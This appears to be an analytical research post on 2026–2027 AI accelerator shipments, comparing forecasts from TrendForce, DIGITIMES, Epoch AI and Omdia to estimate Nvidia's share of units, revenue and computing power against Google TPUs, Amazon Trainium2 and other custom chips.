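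The forecast for 2026 wrongly had Nvidia shipping more Rubin GPUs than Blackwells. Nvidia began production shipments of Vera Rubin only in August. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that the new systems brought in $20 billion in the quarter to October. At $49,000 per GPU, the top of the B300's price range, that is about 400,000 Rubins. To reach the forecast 5.7 million by the end of December, Nvidia would have to sell more than $250 billion worth at that price in about two months. It had almost certainly passed the forecast 1.8 million Blackwells for the year by July.

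### TrendForce's generation mix

TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, publishes each generation's share of Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments. In July 2025 it projected that Blackwell would make up more than 80 percent of them in 2025, according to EMSNow's *Blackwell to Account for Over 80% of NVIDIA's High-End GPU Shipments*. In April 2026 it revised its forecast for 2026 in TrendForce's *Rubin Faces Delay Risks Amid Ongoing Supply Chain Adjustments* (2026):

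| Generation | Earlier forecast for 2026 | April 2026 forecast for 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blackwell | 61% | 71% |
| Rubin | 29% | 22% |
| Hopper | 10% | 7% |

Both columns describe 2026, although TrendForce wrote that Blackwell's share would "grow" from 61 to 71 percent, which sounds like a change from 2025. Each column adds up to 100 percent, and Rubin can't have had 29 percent in 2025, because Nvidia had not yet shipped it. TrendForce expected Blackwell's share to fall from more than 80 percent in 2025 to 71 percent in 2026.

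The firm attributed the change mainly to delays with Rubin, for reasons including the time needed to validate its new memory, a change of networking hardware, higher power use and more demanding liquid cooling. Uncertainty over H200 exports to China lowered Hopper's share.

These percentages can't be converted into numbers of chips because TrendForce didn't publish the total. Blackwell's 71 percent share would be about 4.3 million GPUs if Nvidia shipped 6 million high-end GPUs in 2026, and about 6.4 million if it shipped 9 million. TrendForce forecast that high-end shipments would grow by about 26 percent in 2026, but we can't calculate the total from that without a figure for 2025. Even a high-end total would leave out many of Nvidia's chips, since TrendForce expected mid-range and low-end products to exceed 32 percent of all shipments.

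### The error in the Trainium2 estimate

Estimates can be much less accurate when a company reports neither units nor revenue for a chip, as with Amazon's Trainium2. In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. On February 5, Amazon disclosed that just over 1.4 million had "landed". The estimate was almost 80 percent too high, compared with a 15 percent error for Blackwell.

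Epoch AI based its estimate of Trainium2 chips on data centers rather than sales. Using satellite data and statements from Amazon, it estimated that two sites serving the AI company Anthropic held about 1 million of the chips at the end of 2025. To extend this to a worldwide total, it estimated that those sites held 70 to 85 percent of Anthropic's chips and that Anthropic accounted for 60 to 90 percent of all Trainium2 chips.

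Small differences in those shares change the total a lot. It is about 1.35 million with the highest value for both and about 2.5 million with the lowest. Epoch AI's published version of this calculation has a central estimate of 1.9 million and a 90 percent interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million, which puts Amazon's figure near the bottom of the interval.

Epoch AI now relies mainly on Amazon's disclosure. A year earlier, a Morgan Stanley forecast based on packaging capacity had come closer to Amazon's total. In February 2025, the bank expected TSMC to produce 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year, which is consistent with Amazon's total once the chips from 2024 are added.

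## Nvidia's share of units when custom chips are counted

When custom chips such as Trainium2 are counted, Nvidia's share of units is far below the 98 percent that TechInsights estimated for GPUs alone in 2023. The Taiwanese technology news and research company DIGITIMES published the most detailed recent forecast, *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026), in October. It puts Nvidia's share of units in 2027 at 35.1 percent and Google's at 30.9 percent.

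DIGITIMES gives 2027 unit shipments and most of the growth rates, and the 2026 figures below are calculated from those. The GPU rows include every accelerator that DIGITIMES doesn't class as a custom chip, on the assumption that these are all GPUs.

| | 2026 | 2027 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All high-end accelerators | 15.8 million | 25.951 million | 64.5% |
| Custom chips | 7.2 million | 15.262 million | 110.9% |
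| GPUs | 8.5 million | 10.7 million | 25% |
| Nvidia | 7.7 million | 9.096 million | 18.2% |
| Google | 3.4 million | 8.009 million | 134% |
| Nvidia's share of all accelerators | 49% | 35% | |
| Nvidia's share of GPUs | 90% | 85% | |

In its server research, DIGITIMES defines "high-end" AI servers as those with high-bandwidth memory. If the same definition applies here, the count excludes cheaper cards such as the L40.

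### How well the 2026 figures hold up

The 2026 figures agree with DIGITIMES's earlier forecasts. *Google TPU stays strong, Inventec confident for 2026 server outlook* put Google at 3.325 million TPUs for 2026, within 3 percent of the figure in the table. *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) forecast that Chinese vendors would ship 2.123 million units, about 13 percent of the world total, which implies a total of roughly 16 million. These comparisons show only that the company's forecasts are consistent with each other.

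Nvidia's revenue is a more independent check. Compute revenue was about $132 billion in the six months to July 2026, and about $86 billion in the quarter to October if networking kept the same share of data center revenue. One more quarter at about $90 billion would bring compute revenue for the fiscal year to $308 billion, or $40,000 for each of 7.7 million chips. That is within Epoch AI's price range for Blackwell, so the count is plausible if DIGITIMES counts packages. If it counted dies, the average would be about $80,000 per package, which is far too high.

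Nvidia's share for 2025 is less clear. In July of that year DIGITIMES forecast more than 10 million units, up 38 percent, and ranked Nvidia first, followed by Google, Amazon, Huawei and AMD. Its public summary ranks the vendors without giving their shares, but two rough estimates are possible:

- Nvidia shipped roughly 3.6 million Blackwell packages in 2025, and TrendForce expected Blackwell to exceed 80 percent of its high-end GPUs. That means at most 4.5 million GPUs, or 45 percent of 10 million.
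- TrendForce forecast in April 2026 that Nvidia's high-end shipments would grow by about 26 percent that year. Working back from 7.7 million gives 6.1 million GPUs for 2025, or 61 percent.

The lower estimate fits Nvidia's revenue better. Nvidia's compute revenue is on course to rise by about 90 percent in the fiscal year to January 2027. If it shipped only 26 percent more chips, its revenue per chip would have to rise by about half. Nvidia may therefore have lost little or no unit share in 2026, and the large loss in DIGITIMES's figures is still a forecast.

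### The wider category and the loss of ground

Much of the fall from 98 percent to 35 percent comes from counting accelerators rather than only GPUs. TechInsights' figures for 2023 give Nvidia 98 percent of GPUs but about 60 percent of accelerators, so the change of category accounts for about 38 of the 63 percentage points. The remaining 25 or so are only a rough measure of Nvidia's loss of share between 2023 and 2027, because TechInsights also counted cheaper cards, most of them Nvidia's.

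Nvidia has lost much less share among GPUs alone. In *Broadcom and Marvell land major AI accelerator orders, TSMC remains key manufacturer*, Chuang and Kuo put its share of the GPU market above 90 percent in October 2025, which matches the 90 percent in the table for 2026. Its share is forecast to fall to 85 percent in 2027 as other companies' GPU shipments nearly double, from about 840,000 to 1.6 million.

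A 2024 item in DIGITIMES's *News tagged Cloud AI* projected 3.45 million in-house cloud chips for that year, with Google accounting for more than 70 percent. The July 2025 forecast implies a total of about 7.3 million high-end accelerators in 2024. If both figures cover the same kinds of chips, custom chips were already almost half of the market in 2024. They are 46 percent of DIGITIMES's total for 2026 and 59 percent for 2027.

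Both figures use the same category, so a change of category can't explain the one-year drop from 49 to 35 percent. DIGITIMES expects the market to grow by 10.2 million chips in 2027, with Google accounting for 4.6 million of the increase and Nvidia for 1.4 million. Nvidia's shipments would still reach a record, but its rivals' would grow much faster.

That forecast could easily change. In September 2025 the DIGITIMES article *Tech Forum 2025* forecast that shipments of high-end custom chips would grow by 21 percent a year through 2029, which would slightly more than double them in four years. DIGITIMES now expects them to more than double in 2027.

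Similar-sounding categories can also differ greatly in size. DIGITIMES's *Strong Momentum expected for Data Center AI Chip Packaging in 2025-2030* (2025) counts 30.5 million "data center AI chips" in 2024, about four times as many as the high-end accelerators. The larger figure includes mid-range GPUs, networking chips and the CPUs in AI servers.

### When custom chips overtake GPUs

DIGITIMES expects custom chips to outsell GPUs for the first time in 2027. TrendForce's *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth* (2025) predicted that custom-chip shipments would "surpass those of GPUs" as companies deployed more of them by 2026. TechChannel News' *Next wave of cloud and AI adoption to drive demand* took this to mean volume and wrote that custom chips could lead for the first time in 2026.

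TrendForce almost certainly meant growth. Three weeks earlier, its *ASIC Set to Outpace GPU* (2025) had forecast that shipments of servers with the cloud companies' own chips would grow by 44.6 percent in 2026, compared with 16.1 percent for GPU servers. TrendForce's later forecast for 2026 still showed GPU servers outnumbering custom-chip servers by about five to two.

The research firm Omdia expects custom chip shipments to pass GPU shipments in 2028, with 10.5 million custom chips and 10.1 million GPUs, according to the Chinese newspaper Securities Times (证券时报) in *Omdia：预计2028年AI ASIC出货量将超过GPU*. Omdia's GPU figure is close to DIGITIMES's 10.7 million for 2027, but its custom chip figure is almost 5 million lower than DIGITIMES's, despite being for a later year. Analysts also have the least information about custom chips, as Epoch AI's 80 percent overestimate of Trainium2 showed.

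### Shares of chips and shares of servers

TrendForce estimated that Nvidia would hold about 70 percent of the AI chip market in 2025, without specifying whether it meant units or revenue. The figure fits revenue well. TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) put the market for AI processors and accelerators at $220 billion in 2025, and Nvidia's compute revenue for the fiscal year to January 2026 was $162 billion, or 74 percent of that. A 70 percent share of high-end units would be above both rough estimates for 2025.

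In *Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026*, TrendForce expects GPU systems to make up 69.7 percent of AI servers in 2026 and custom-chip systems 27.8 percent. The 69.7 percent counts servers rather than chips and includes servers with AMD's GPUs, so it isn't Nvidia's share of units. In *NVIDIA Expands Product Portfolio to Address AI Training and Inference* (2026), TrendForce forecasts that custom-chip systems will reach nearly 40 percent by 2030.

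A server share and a chip share are linked by the number of chips in each server:

chip share = server share × (vendor's chips per server ÷ average chips per server)

TrendForce's *AI Server Industry Analysis-2Q26* (2026) forecasts almost 2.8 million AI servers for 2026, up 30.5 percent. At the shares above, about 1.95 million of them would contain GPUs and 780,000 would contain custom chips. Dividing DIGITIMES's chip counts by these numbers gives 4.4 high-end GPUs per GPU server and 9.3 custom chips per custom-chip server. The GPU average is low at least partly because TrendForce also covers servers with mid-range GPUs, which DIGITIMES leaves out of its chip count. This helps explain why custom chips are 46 percent of the chips DIGITIMES counts but are in 28 percent of the servers TrendForce counts.

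DIGITIMES's *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (2026) predicts that 4.65 million AI servers will ship in 2027, with Google's TPU servers making up more than 40 percent and outnumbering Nvidia's. Yet the company's October forecast has Nvidia shipping more chips than Google that year. The two forecasts can both be true if Nvidia's servers hold more chips than Google's. Forty percent of 4.65 million is 1.86 million servers, which works out to about 4.3 TPUs each.

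Rack-sized systems make server counts even harder to compare. An NVL72 has 18 trays with four GPUs each, so a tracker could count it as one server or as 18. TrendForce's 28 percent for all custom-chip servers in 2026 and DIGITIMES's 40 percent for Google alone in 2027 therefore don't form a single trend.

### Units, revenue and computing power in 2026

The table below shows how much Nvidia's three shares could differ in 2026. The chip counts come from DIGITIMES's forecast, while the prices and computing power per chip are round numbers chosen for illustration.

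| | Nvidia | All others | Nvidia's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 7.7 million | 8.1 million | 49% |
| Price per chip | $40,000 | $10,000 | |
| Revenue | $308 billion | $81 billion | 79% |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 2.5 | 1.5 | |
| H100-equivalents | 19.3 million | 12.2 million | 61% |

The result isn't very sensitive to the rivals' price. Nvidia would have 88 percent of revenue if their chips averaged $5,000 and 66 percent if they averaged $20,000.

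Epoch AI's estimates support a large price gap. The TPU price is what Google pays Broadcom, and the Trainium2 price is SemiAnalysis's estimate of what each chip costs Amazon.

| Chip | Price | H100-equivalents | Price per H100-equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TPUv7 | $12,000 | 2.3 | $5,200 |
| Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.66 | $6,100 |
| B200, in GB200 systems | $33,000–$42,000 | 2.5 | $13,200–$16,800 |

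Google's smaller v6e costs about $4,100, so the average TPU price depends on the mix of models. Outside estimates of the v7's price range from $8,000 to $13,000. The "all others" column also includes AMD's GPUs and Chinese chips, so the $10,000 average is a rough assumption.

The chips' production costs differ much less than their prices. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make and a TPUv7 $4,600 to $5,500. Most of the price gap therefore comes from Nvidia's margin, although Nvidia's price includes some server parts while the TPU price covers only the chip module.

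The gap between revenue share and compute share indicates pricing power better than revenue share alone. In the illustration, Nvidia supplies 61 percent of the computing power but collects 79 percent of the revenue, because its customers pay about 2.4 times as much for the same rated performance. Omdia expects GPU revenue to stay ahead of custom-chip revenue through 2032 because GPU prices are very high and still rising.

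Part of that gap could close without any change in shipments. Epoch AI tries to use the price that the final customer pays, so it plans to raise its average TPU price once Google sells the chips to outside customers such as Anthropic. That would lower Nvidia's estimated revenue share.

Compute share is the most useful of the three for questions about how much AI the world can train and run. Epoch AI put Nvidia's share of total AI computing power above 60 percent in early 2026. That is close to the illustration's 61 percent, but partly by luck, since Epoch AI's total includes chips sold in earlier years.

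Unit share is most useful for questions about physical volume, such as how many packages TSMC has to assemble. Even there, a large package with a lot of memory takes more capacity than a small one.

### Huang's forecast that chip sales will double

DIGITIMES forecasts 18 percent growth for Nvidia in 2027, far less than Jensen Huang has predicted. At an event in Scotland on September 17, 2026, Huang told reporters that he expected Nvidia to sell twice as many chips in the coming year, according to *Nvidia's Huang expects to sell twice as many chips next year* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. *Nvidia CEO draws line on AI safety after alarming incidents* (Betz, 2026) also reports the projection.

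Counting dies instead of packages can't explain the difference, because Blackwell and Rubin packages both have two GPU dies, so the two counts grow at the same rate. Even if Rubin Ultra, the next version, had four, it would need to make up about 70 percent of Nvidia's packages in 2027 for the number of dies to double while packages grew 18 percent.

Timing explains more of the difference. DIGITIMES compares calendar years, while Huang spoke in September about the coming year, and shipments were rising quickly. Taipei Times' *Nvidia to expand capacity through next year* (2026) reports that he said in June that Nvidia had already raised capacity "by 2x for the second half" of 2026. Some of the increase he described in September may therefore fall in late 2026, which DIGITIMES includes in its base year.

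Dividing Nvidia's compute revenue by the middle of Epoch AI's B300 price range gives a rough estimate of 6.2 million GPUs for the 12 months to October 2026. If Nvidia then shipped at DIGITIMES's 2027 rate of 9.1 million a year, shipments would grow almost 50 percent over the next 12 months, which is well above 18 percent but only about half the growth needed to double.

Huang may also have used "chips" more broadly than DIGITIMES, whose figure covers only high-end accelerators. Nvidia also sells CPUs, networking chips and, since 2026, LPUs, which are inference chips based on Groq's technology. TrendForce's *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments* (2026) forecasts demand for several hundred thousand LPUs in 2026, doubling in 2027.

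Nvidia's formal guidance is lower than Huang's forecast. In August the company forecast 70 percent revenue growth for its next fiscal year and warned that memory shortages would limit its expansion, as Global News reported. According to Constantin, Kress said revenue could double if supply allowed. Huang's forecast is therefore closer to what Nvidia thinks it could sell than to what it has told investors to expect.

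But the guidance is also hard to reconcile with DIGITIMES. Nvidia's next fiscal year nearly matches calendar 2027, so timing no longer explains the difference. If Nvidia shipped 18 percent more GPUs, revenue per GPU would have to rise by 44 percent for revenue to grow by 70 percent. If it shipped twice as many, revenue per GPU would have to fall by 15 percent, just as Nvidia moves to a newer generation. If revenue per GPU rose by a more ordinary 10 to 20 percent, Nvidia would ship 42 to 55 percent more GPUs.

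DIGITIMES and Nvidia therefore probably disagree about 2027. If Nvidia's shipments grew by 50 percent and every other company matched DIGITIMES's forecast, Nvidia would have 41 percent of units rather than 35 percent. If its shipments doubled, it would have 48 percent, almost the same as in 2026.
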